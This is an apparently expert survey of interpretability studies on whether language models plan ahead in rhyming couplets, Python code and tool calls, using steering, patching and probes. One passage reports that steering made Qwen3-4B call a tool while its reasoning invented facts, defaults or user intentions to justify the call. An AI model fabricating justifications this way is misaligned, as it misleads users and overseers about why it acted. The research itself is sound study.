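Hanna and Ameisen then had the Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its attribution graphs looked quite different from Haiku's. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed", and the model completes the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It begins this line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the "-ayed" sound. The model then copies the sound forward and uses it to pick a rhyming word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated the line-end features too early, the model rhymed more than two words early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

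To test for planning, one experiment suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given how often they rhyme normally. This shows that they plan the rhyme before writing the second line.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the line written under steering, then had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to lead up to that rhyme, the model should have reached the rhyme more easily from it than from the original line, but there was almost no difference. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models it had changed them more than random sampling does, but the new words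 did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. An experiment on tool calls could have the same problem, because steering may change a call without making it fit the expected result.

Some graphs showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In these, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active a few tokens early and helped to produce "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes led to phrases like "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

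### Planning for a sound in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with simpler tools. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's hidden state at a chosen position, either the last word or the newline. To steer from sound 1 to sound 2, they added

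$$s_{1\to2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

to that one token, where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In all but the models weakest at rhyming, steering produced the target sound about as often as the models rhyme correctly without steering. Maar and colleagues then ran their fragment-completion test for backward planning. In every model, unsteered lines led to the original rhyme sound more often than chance. This could reflect topic, since a first line ending in "sea" may lead to a second line about the shore, which might suggest other words with the same sound. The steered lines are better evidence of planning because the first line stays the same while the target sound changes. They led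 to the new sound about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

Steering towards a particular word worked less well. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. At the end of the first line, these models seem to represent the rhyme sound more strongly than any one word, while Haiku's "rabbit" features are more specific.

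The same method worked on questions whose answer was a noun. Maar and colleagues paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", and at the end of the question they steered each model towards the other noun in the pair. All 23 models shifted between "a" and "an" to match that noun.

A further test on Gemma 3 27B separates planning from improvisation more directly, with mixed results. When the prompt says that 4 of 7 keys were lost, the model normally writes that there "are 3". Steering it towards 1 on this prompt produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Writing "is" into the answer without steering never produced "1", so the change in verb did not cause the change in number, and the steering vector must have carried something about the number itself. Across all the test prompts, however, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb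 in about half of the cases and never changed the number, as expected if the model chose the verb without using a planned answer.

### Rhyme information that a model stores but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* looked more closely at which token the model relies on, testing 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In general text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In couplets, where the rhyming word comes on average eight tokens after the newline, a probe at the newline did far better. Its advantage over probes at later positions grew with model size.

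Patching gave different results. The experiment used pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Copying the state at "fear" into the "fright" run might make the second line end with "someone would appear". The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the state was copied at all layers for one position.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
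|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the smaller models exceeded 7% at the newline. The rhyme was readable there in many of them, but their output depended on the rhyme word itself. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the newline partway up the network. Copying a single layer at the rhyme word works well in early layers and stops working around layer 30. Copying at the newline begins to work at about the same point and peaks at 63% at layer 33.

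Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this handoff. Substituting only the rhyme information that these heads bring to the newline switched 57% of the lines, compared with at most 63% when the whole state was replaced. Random sets of heads had no effect. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%), but a steering experiment with much more data found the same handoff.

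The position matters because a model can attend back to "fright" when it reaches the rhyme, without having planned anything. The prompt already contains the sound, and copying in the state at "fear" is much like changing the prompt. A newline has no sound of its own, so if the state there controls the rhyme, the model must have moved the information there before starting the line. Even then, it may have moved only the sound, without selecting a word. *Where's the Plan?* scored only the final rhyme, so what it calls a causally active planning site is evidence of forward planning but doesn't show whether the model also plans backward.

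Steering at the newline can also mislead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested open models with cross-layer transcoders, the kind of dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku. The prompt ended at a newline, so the model had the whole next line to write, and steering towards a chosen word was applied there. This changed only the next token. The usual score could still record a success, because a line that began with "around" counted as redirected if it happened to end with "around" or "found". Someone steering towards a tool's name would likewise need to check that the model hadn't written the name straight away.

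### Why two studies of couplets disagree

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3's couplets, whereas Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, including Qwen3. Their definitions are almost the same, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in their tests.

Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model supplied the last word. Steering alone could produce the rhyme, so any effect of the rewritten words had to show up in addition to it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line so that even slight help from the remaining words would show, and they counted any effect above chance. Maar and colleagues also steered with the full average difference between two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen steered with individual features, chosen by a rule that by their own account missed many of the relevant ones, so they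 may have changed only part of the plan.

Both results would follow if these models prepare for a rhyme mainly over the last few words. Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. Substituting these heads' steered outputs recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they examined. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a difference only near the end of the second line. A phrase like "in the night" would then pass a test of whether the line leads to the right sound, even though the model had no ending planned when it began the line. Haiku prepares earlier, since injecting "green" could change its line from the first word.

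### Separate circuits within ordinary text

The most important finding for the reuse question is that these models don't seem to have a single planning mechanism even for English sentences. When Qwen3 chooses between "a" and "an", features for the noun influence features for the article. Planning a couplet depends on features that track where the line ends and on attention that retrieves a sound. This difference is the basis for Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan piecemeal. They think what a model learns depends on the training loss, how common and how hard a task is, and how much capacity the model has. A small model may learn to plan for articles but never for couplets.

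Maar and colleagues saw a similar division in Gemma 2 9B. When the model answers a question, the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little, and a head in layer 39 appears to matter more.

This counts against easy transfer to tool calls. If practice with articles doesn't teach a model to plan couplets, there is little reason to expect practice with couplets to help it choose a shell command. The piecemeal account predicts instead that a model will learn to plan its tool calls when its training includes enough of them and rewards getting them right. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model is always given the correct next token, whatever it would have written. They expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure, because it makes a model continue from its own mistakes. A model that learns tool use this way could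 learn to plan its tool calls without reusing the mechanisms it uses to plan text.

The case is not conclusive. The circuits follow the same general outline, in which a representation of the target activates other features that adjust the words before it, and neither study measures how many components the circuits share. The largest model in Hanna and Ameisen's circuit analysis has 14 billion parameters, and part of their explanation is that small models lack the capacity for every kind of planning. A larger model might develop a more general mechanism, although it would also have more capacity for separate circuits.

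### Which model and task to start from

Gemma-3-27B writing couplets is the best available source of a text-planning mechanism. It is the only open model in these studies with both a demonstrated planning site at the newline and a short list of attention heads that feed it. Maar and colleagues' test for backward planning gives similar results whether they steer the model at the last word or at the newline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also trained a natural language autoencoder on it. The evidence of a planned word is clearer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't inspect that model. Gemma-2-2B would take less compute to study, but it appears to improvise the carrot couplet.

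The five heads influence the final rhyme, but *Where's the Plan?* did not test whether they also shape the words that lead up to it. To test this before moving on to tool calls, a researcher could disable the heads while the model writes the second line, then remove the first line and the last word and check whether the remaining words still lead to the rhyme. If they do, the heads carry information about the rhyme but are not needed for backward planning, and would be the wrong components to look for in a tool call.

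Another drawback of couplets is that the plan may consist largely of a sound. Heads that specialise in sounds would not help the model choose between `cat` and `tail`, so finding them inactive during tool calls would not rule out reuse of some other text-planning mechanism. The same model should therefore also be tested on questions that require "a" or "an", where it has to plan a meaning. The overlap between the mechanisms for these two text tasks would provide a baseline. If the model still chooses the right article with the rhyme heads disabled, a similar result for tool calls would be unsurprising.

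Qwen3-14B is a good second model for the article task, because Hanna and Ameisen have already identified its planning features and ruled out a purely direct effect. But the article comes immediately before the noun, so the task only tests planning over a short distance. In a better source task, the planned word would depend on meaning, and several earlier words would have to lead up to it. For instance, a researcher could give the model a riddle and ask for a sentence that ends with the answer. The test that Maar and colleagues devised for couplets would work for this task with little change.

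## Looking for the same kind of plan in written code

In code, as in prose, a token often depends on one that comes later. For example, a Python program that sorts pairs by their second element has to give the sorting function an extra argument, and the comma that introduces this argument comes well before the number that picks out the second element. The model writes both tokens itself, so tests designed for prose also work on code. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a couplet and to programming tasks in one small model, Gemma-2-2B. This is the closest existing comparison between planning in text and in code.

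### Two criteria for a planning feature

Nainani and colleagues took their features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) trained on every layer of the model. When the model is about to write token $y_n$, a feature counts as planning for a later token $y_m$ if it meets two criteria.

The future-token encoding criterion tests whether a feature promotes the future token $y_m$. When feature $f$ in layer $l$ is active, it adds a direction $W_l[f]$ to the residual stream. Multiplying that direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature passes if the score for $y_m$ is among the $K$ highest, with $K = 10$ in the published cases.

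To test a feature for precursor influence, Nainani and colleagues remove it by subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ from the residual stream at an earlier token, then let the model write the rest again. The feature passes if the next token $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ no longer appears.

This test is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's backward-planning condition, because it only requires the earlier tokens to change, not to suit the target. The parts of the test also overlap, because once steering changes $y_n$, the model continues from different text and may never reach $y_m$, even if the feature had nothing to do with $y_m$.

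### Narrowing the search

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens offers about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position. (Nainani and colleagues print 4.2 million, which is too low by a factor of ten.) They can't rerun the model for each one, so they narrow the search in five steps:

1. **Find the features behind the next token.** If $m$ is the probability of $y_n$ and $a$ is a feature's activation, they estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero from the slope of $m$ at ten points between $a$ and zero:
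$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = -\frac{a}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a'}\right|_{a'=(1-k/10)\,a}$$
Starting from the largest effects, they build the smallest circuit that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction. It usually contains 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. **Keep those that promote a later token.** Features with the same layer, position and target form a group, with about 50 members on average.
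3. **Steer each group.** They subtract all of a group's directions together, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
4. **Find where the plan begins.** They work backwards through the positions where a surviving group is active, to find the earliest one that still matters.
5. **Look for improvisation.** They repeat the steering just before $y_m$. A feature that affects $y_m$ only at that point counts as improvising.

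Some cases get the label "can't say". If $y_m$ already occurs in the prompt, the feature may only reflect a word the model has read. If steering produces nonsense, the loss of $y_m$ is weak evidence of a plan. In one such case, suppressing a minus sign made the model write row after row of quotation marks.

Excluding words that appear in the prompt is a sensible precaution, but it rules out a lot of code, because code often repeats names from the prompt. It would rule out even more in tool use, where the prompt normally lists every available tool by name. Tool use would need a different safeguard, such as comparing prompts that list the same tools but require different ones.

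The programming tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with unit tests. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves 120 of them, and Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 of those. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. The model could also switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a task, and they found no rule that predicted which it would do.

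### A comma that may depend on a later "1"

One task asks for a function that sorts pairs such as `('English', 88)` and `('Science', 90)` by their second value. The tuned model's solution ends with this line:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value. Just before the model writes the comma, its circuit contains a feature at the word `sorted`, in the lowest layer, whose top-scoring token is "1". The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the function ended there. The shortened program runs, but it sorts by subject name and fails the tests.

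They conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1". That is plausible, and it would make the comma much like the "an" before "accountant". But the model could not write the "1" once the bracket had closed, so the disappearance of the "1" is no more evidence of planning than the change in the comma already was. The features might simply promote a comma after `sorted`, since calls to this function often include a key.

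A researcher could separate these explanations by supplying the comma while still suppressing the features. If the model then wrote `x[0]`, the features must also have carried information about the index. The researcher could also ask for the third value in a list of triples and check whether features for "2" become active instead at the word `sorted`.

### A formula that turns into a recursion

Another task asks for the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers. After dealing with the smallest values of $n$, the tuned model returns the closed form:

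`(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`

Nainani and colleagues report that features for "2" already influence the model when it writes the first bracket. When those features were suppressed, the model instead wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, a recursive call that adds one each time. For $n = 5$ this returns 5, but the correct answer is 35.

This is better evidence than the sorting case in one respect. The steered program is a complete alternative, and switching to recursion didn't require dropping the "2", since a correct recursion would add $n(n+1)/2$ at each step. However, the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which appears in both programs. If the appendix is right, the case doesn't meet the criteria.

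The position of the supposed plan is a more serious problem. The pipeline traces it back to the word "find" in the request, where the model has read only a general instruction ending in "Write a function to find". The state at "find" therefore can't contain any information about tetrahedral numbers, and the same features would be equally active in any task that opened with the same words. Suppressing them may well disturb the program, but they can't be a plan for this formula. Features at later positions could be, but some features that meet the criteria clearly are not.

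A third case avoids this problem. The task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes `digits`, a feature in layer 17 promotes "sort", a word that isn't in the prompt. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model wrote a coherent but wrong program that returns the largest single digit. By this point the model has read the whole request, and its solution depends on sorting. But "sort" is only two tokens away, so the model is planning about as far ahead as in the "an accountant" example.

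The "sort" feature might also promote `digits` directly, without the model using "sort" as a target. Hanna and Ameisen ran a control for such direct effects on Qwen3, but Nainani and colleagues report none.

### Matches by chance

Even if features promoted tokens at random, some would match a later token. Take a circuit of 25,000 feature positions, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a program with 20 different tokens still to come. The expected number of accidental matches is

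$$25{,}000 \times 20 \times \frac{10}{256{,}000} \approx 20.$$

The true number is probably higher for tokens as common as "1" and "2". Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though nine of their ten top tokens seemed unrelated to the task.

The steering step should remove many accidental matches, but trying several strengths gives each group several chances to pass. The strengths were also large enough to turn some outputs into nonsense. The test lacks a comparison with random features suppressed at the same position and strength. This comparison could matter because when *Planning or Improvisation?* steered with random features and directions just before the output, many of them made common words such as "that" 10 to 200 times more likely, although the probabilities remained tiny.

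### The same tasks before instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. If the labels were unrelated to success, the chance of all six failures being planning tasks would be about 1 in 78. The tuned model's score of 100% is uninformative, because Nainani and colleagues selected tasks that it solves. The planning tasks may also be harder, which could explain the base model's failures.

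The pipeline found signs of planning in the base model too, including in some of its failures. On the digits task, the base model planned for "max" and never sorted. Suppressing "sort" in the tuned model produced the same failed program. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for "2" and "-", and wrote the wrong formula $1 + 2(n-1)$. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "-", the model wrote the correct formula.

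This repair is some of the best evidence in the study, because random damage rarely turns a wrong program into a right one. But it may have a simpler explanation, since making a minus sign less likely would also rule out the wrong formula. Planning for the token "2" can't explain the repair, because both formulas contain it.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target but doesn't create planning. Maar and colleagues similarly found that base models showed some planning when writing verse, and that their tuned versions generally scored higher on planning measures.

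### The couplet that Gemma-2-2B improvises

Given the carrot line that Lindsey and colleagues used with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline at each step of this line and found no feature that met both criteria. They also inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contained features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. The model seems to have combined the sound and the theme at the end of the line, which fits with "a crunchy habit" rhyming but making little sense.

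One couplet is a small sample, and the criteria may be poorly suited to verse. They require a feature to encode a particular later word, so a feature for the rhyme sound would fail the future-token encoding criterion if "habit" was not among its top ten tokens, even if the feature shaped the whole line.

The prompt may also have been poorly suited to eliciting planning. Jacopin (2026) found in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the base model never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet.

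*Planning or Improvisation?* provides better evidence for improvisation, from an experiment that needed no dictionary of features. The experiment used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before a newline, and copied the base model's whole state at that newline from one poem into the other. Only 11 of 1,260 new lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without copying. The states at the newline differed between the poems, so the model had stored something about the rhyme word there, but it barely used it.

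### Planning in code without planning in verse

If the labels are right, Gemma-2-2B plans some of its code but improvises its couplets, so it has no mechanism for planning verse that it could reuse for code. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan task by task. Nainani and colleagues chose programming partly because Gemma 2 was trained on a lot of code, which would have given it many chances to learn to plan in code.

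The evidence for planning is stronger for the improvised couplet than for code, since at least one of the published code cases includes a feature that can't be a plan. Even if all 13 planning labels are correct, they come from a single model, Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, on short tasks it was known to solve. A larger model that plans both couplets and code might still use the same components for both. Gemma-2-2B might also share components between code and some other text task, such as choosing between "a" and "an". Running the same pipeline on that choice would test this with little extra work.

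A stronger test would use code in which the target determines what comes before it. In Python, `for i, x in enumerate(items)` numbers the items in a list, while `for a, b in zip(items, prices)` pairs up two lists. In both, the variable names depend on the function but come before it. A researcher could collect requests that call for `enumerate` or `zip` and steer the model from `enumerate` towards `zip` at the end of the request. If the model were planning backward, the variable names should change to suit `zip`. To check that the steering does more than make the model prefer certain names, the researcher could then fix the names as `i, x` and see whether the model still becomes more likely to write `zip`.

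Even a clear success would concern only tokens the model writes. At best, the tetrahedral features represent a "2" in the source code, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model represents the 35 that the function should return. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to studying the behaviour of programs. Its probes predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead, but probes don't provide causal evidence.

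## Testing whether the choice of tool is settled before the call

A tool's name is convenient to study because the prompt lists the few possible names and researchers can see which one the model writes. Several studies from 2026 looked in the model's hidden state for this choice, or for the simpler choice of whether to call a tool at all, before it appeared in the output.

### One vector for each tool

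Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, gave models a list of 15 tools, such as `get_weather`, `send_email` and `play_music`, and a one-line request. They also supplied the start of the answer, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the name was the next thing the model had to write. At that quotation mark they recorded the hidden state $h_i^{(j)}$ for $n$ example requests that needed tool $i$, where $n$ was two or three, and averaged the states into a tool vector:

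$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i^{(j)}.$$

To predict the tool for a new request with state $h$, they picked the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to $h$. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the difference between the two vectors to the state, once, at the same token:

$$\hat\imath = \arg\max_i \frac{h \cdot \bar h_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \bar h_i\rVert}, \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a).$$

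In most of the experiments $\alpha$ was 0.7.

The predictions are weak evidence that a model has chosen a tool before the call. On BFCL, a public benchmark of tool calls, a small text encoder given only the request identified the right tool 81% of the time. Predictions from the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models were right 53% to 74% of the time, although the models themselves wrote the right name in at least 90% of cases. The states may therefore reflect little more than the topic of the request, the same problem that Sion's text baseline showed. They do have some connection with the models' errors, since a call was more likely to be wrong when the request was almost equally close to two tool vectors. The AUC was 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

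Steering gave clearer results. In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, on requests that weren't used to compute the vectors. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. Topic can't explain the whole effect, because steering still switched 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen3 4B on an airline customer-service benchmark where every tool concerns flights and bookings.

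### Why only 165 of the 210 pairs could switch

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer. No later layer can carry the change to other positions, so it affects only the scores for the next token. The model then computes the rest of the tool's name from the unedited prompt.

This matters because four of the 15 names begin with the token "get": `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. If a researcher steers a weather request towards `get_news`, the model writes "get", which it would have written anyway, and goes on to complete `get_weather`. The pairs divide as follows:

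| From | To | Pairs | Most that can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 11 other tools | Another of the 11 | 110 | 110 |
| A "get" tool | One of the 11 | 44 | 44 |
| One of the 11 | A "get" tool | 44 | 11 |
| A "get" tool | Another "get" tool | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 210 | 165 |

The maximum in the third row is only 11 because the model always completes "get" the same way for a given request, so each source can reach at most one of the four targets. The three strongest models switched 161 to 163 pairs, almost all that were possible. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools so that each name had its own first token, the success rate rose from 56% to 89% in Gemma 3 4B and from 71% to 90% in Qwen3 4B.

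Steering at the last layer therefore determines only the first token, and the tokens after it still depend on the request. It does not make the model plan to use a different tool.

### Real tools, similar tools and arguments

Steering was less reliable with the names of real tools. One list from the ToolBench benchmark had five domains with three tools each, and the three names in a domain shared a first token. In the eight larger models, steering moved the call to the right domain in at least 87% of pairs but to the right tool in only 23% to 37%. A cruder direction built from the average of each domain produced the same successes and failures in all three models that Wu and colleagues checked. On two customer-service lists, steering succeeded in 47% to 77% of pairs for an airline and 10% to 77% for a shop.

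Steering never switched `send_email` to `send_message` in any of the three models tested on near-synonyms. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to tool vectors that are nearly parallel. But both names begin with "send", so the first-token limit alone may explain this failure. The vectors for `get_weather` and `fetch_weather` were even closer to parallel, yet steering worked in half of those trials. Similarity does seem to matter somewhat. In a larger test with ten similar tools per request, steering switched 47% to 57% of the most similar third of pairs and 67% to 84% of the least similar third.

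After steering switched the tool, the arguments often suited the new one. When a question about the weather in Tokyo became a web search, Gemma 3 4B wrote the query "weather in Tokyo". When a request for a 7am alarm became a stock lookup, it supplied Apple's ticker symbol. As a control, Wu and colleagues wrote the new tool's name into the prompt without steering, and Gemma's arguments fitted the new tool 70% of the time, as often as with steering. The model could therefore be adapting the arguments to a name it has already written, without having planned the whole call. Attempts to control an argument's value with a vector failed, so the experiments give no evidence that the state before the call contains a plan for anything beyond the name.

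### Steering in the middle layers

The model's output matrix has a row of weights for each token, and adding a token's row to the final state raises that token's score. A steering direction that only raised the score of a tool-name token in this way would switch the call without showing how the model chooses a tool.

Wu and colleagues therefore compared their steering direction with an output direction, the difference between the rows for the two names' first tokens. They gave both the same length and tried them at different depths. These are the success rates on up to 100 pairs at one middle layer and at the last layer:

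| Model | Layer | Steering direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 44% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23 | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 35 (last) | 67% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 26% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 53% | 73% |

They then removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the output directions of all 15 names. In the middle layers, at least 92% of the switches still occurred, but at the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched. So in the middle layers the vector carries information that later layers turn into a name, much as the "accountant" features in Qwen3 worked through other features to produce "an".

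The choice happens many layers before the output, but the steered token comes immediately before the tool's name. The name's first token is therefore only one token away, which falls short of Hanna and Ameisen's two-token minimum for planning.

The "get" tools allow a simple test of whether the model plans past the next token. A researcher could steer the state at the quotation mark from `get_weather` to `get_news` in a middle layer, where later positions can still attend to the edited state. The model would write "get" in either case. If it then wrote "news", the state at the quotation mark would have determined a word after an unchanged token, which would be forward planning over a very short distance.

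Wu and colleagues also looked for the components involved in choosing a tool. They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time with its output on a request for a different tool. In Gemma 3 4B, two heads in the middle of the network mattered most, and the strongest head had three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward block. In Qwen3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest block had about equal effects. These heads can't yet be compared with the five that carry rhymes in Gemma-3-27B, because the two experiments used different models. Gemma-3-27B would suit both experiments, since tool vectors switched the choice of tool in 163 pairs in that model.

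### Reading the decision before any reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they act, so hundreds of tokens separate the end of the prompt from the call. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether such models have already decided to call a tool when they start to reason. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with examples from BFCL and from When2Call, a benchmark that tests when a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline.

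Just before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe's predictions matched those of the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Some of this success may come from easy prompts. When2Call includes prompts with no tools, and the BFCL examples mix requests that match the available tool with requests that don't. A reader could often guess from such a prompt whether a call would follow. The main results include no comparison with a classifier that uses only the text, so it is unclear how much information the hidden state adds beyond the prompt itself.

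Esakkiraja and colleagues then took the average state before reasoning on examples that led to a call and subtracted the average on those that didn't. They added or subtracted multiples of this vector on 100 new examples for each condition. At the highest strength, the decision flipped this often:

| Model and mode | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
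| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The control was a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false. Steering with it flipped no decisions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

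The reasoning often justified the new decision. One user wrote "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user might want the volume changed, and set it to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and classified 53 of those as cases where the model had invented facts, default values or intentions to support the call.

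These flips show that the vector influences the decision, but not that the model normally makes the decision before it reasons. Although the vector came from states at the end of the prompt, Esakkiraja and colleagues added it throughout the prompt and the whole generation, so it was still acting on the model when the call began. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning than without, as we would expect if the vector's effect accumulates while the model reasons.

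### Decisions that form during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found almost the opposite for a different kind of decision, in which Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier reached from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but this is less impressive than it looks because the probe can pick up information from the arguments the model has written out by then.

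Training can move the decision earlier. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, while the text baseline stayed at 0.621. They also tested whether the untuned model used its reasoning, by giving it either the first half of its original reasoning or filler of the same length. Compared with the filler, the first half brought the decision modestly but reliably closer to the one the model had made with its full reasoning.

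The two studies may differ mainly in how far the prompt already settles the decision. When a user asks for the weather and the model has a weather tool, there is little to decide, whereas the right moment to interrupt a conversation is much harder to judge. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar pattern in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which tested five instruction-tuned models on yes-or-no questions. Probes applied before the reasoning reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added little to most models' accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped more, the probes reached only 0.69 to 0.88.

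In those five models, steering with the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering with random directions at right angles to it. Steering failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, where it flipped a negligible number of answers compared with random directions even on anachronisms, for which the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the text of the reasoning, but say their steering method may not suit such models. Esakkiraja and colleagues also read tool decisions from GPT-OSS 20B before it reasoned, but they didn't try to steer it. Those early decisions might therefore have little effect on the call.

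### A default to call and the features that suppress it

Of these studies, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision in the most detail. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. In this mode, the first token shows whether the model has chosen to call a tool, because a tool call opens with a special marker and a direct answer opens with ordinary text. The researchers built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called its tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in prose when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

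Copying the state at the last prompt token in layer 24 from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a call every time. Averaging the difference over 300 pairs gave what Gong and colleagues call the tool-call vector,

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{write}}) - h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\right],$$

where "write" and "discuss" each stand for a group of similar verbs. On the 200 remaining pairs, adding the vector always caused a call and subtracting it always prevented one.

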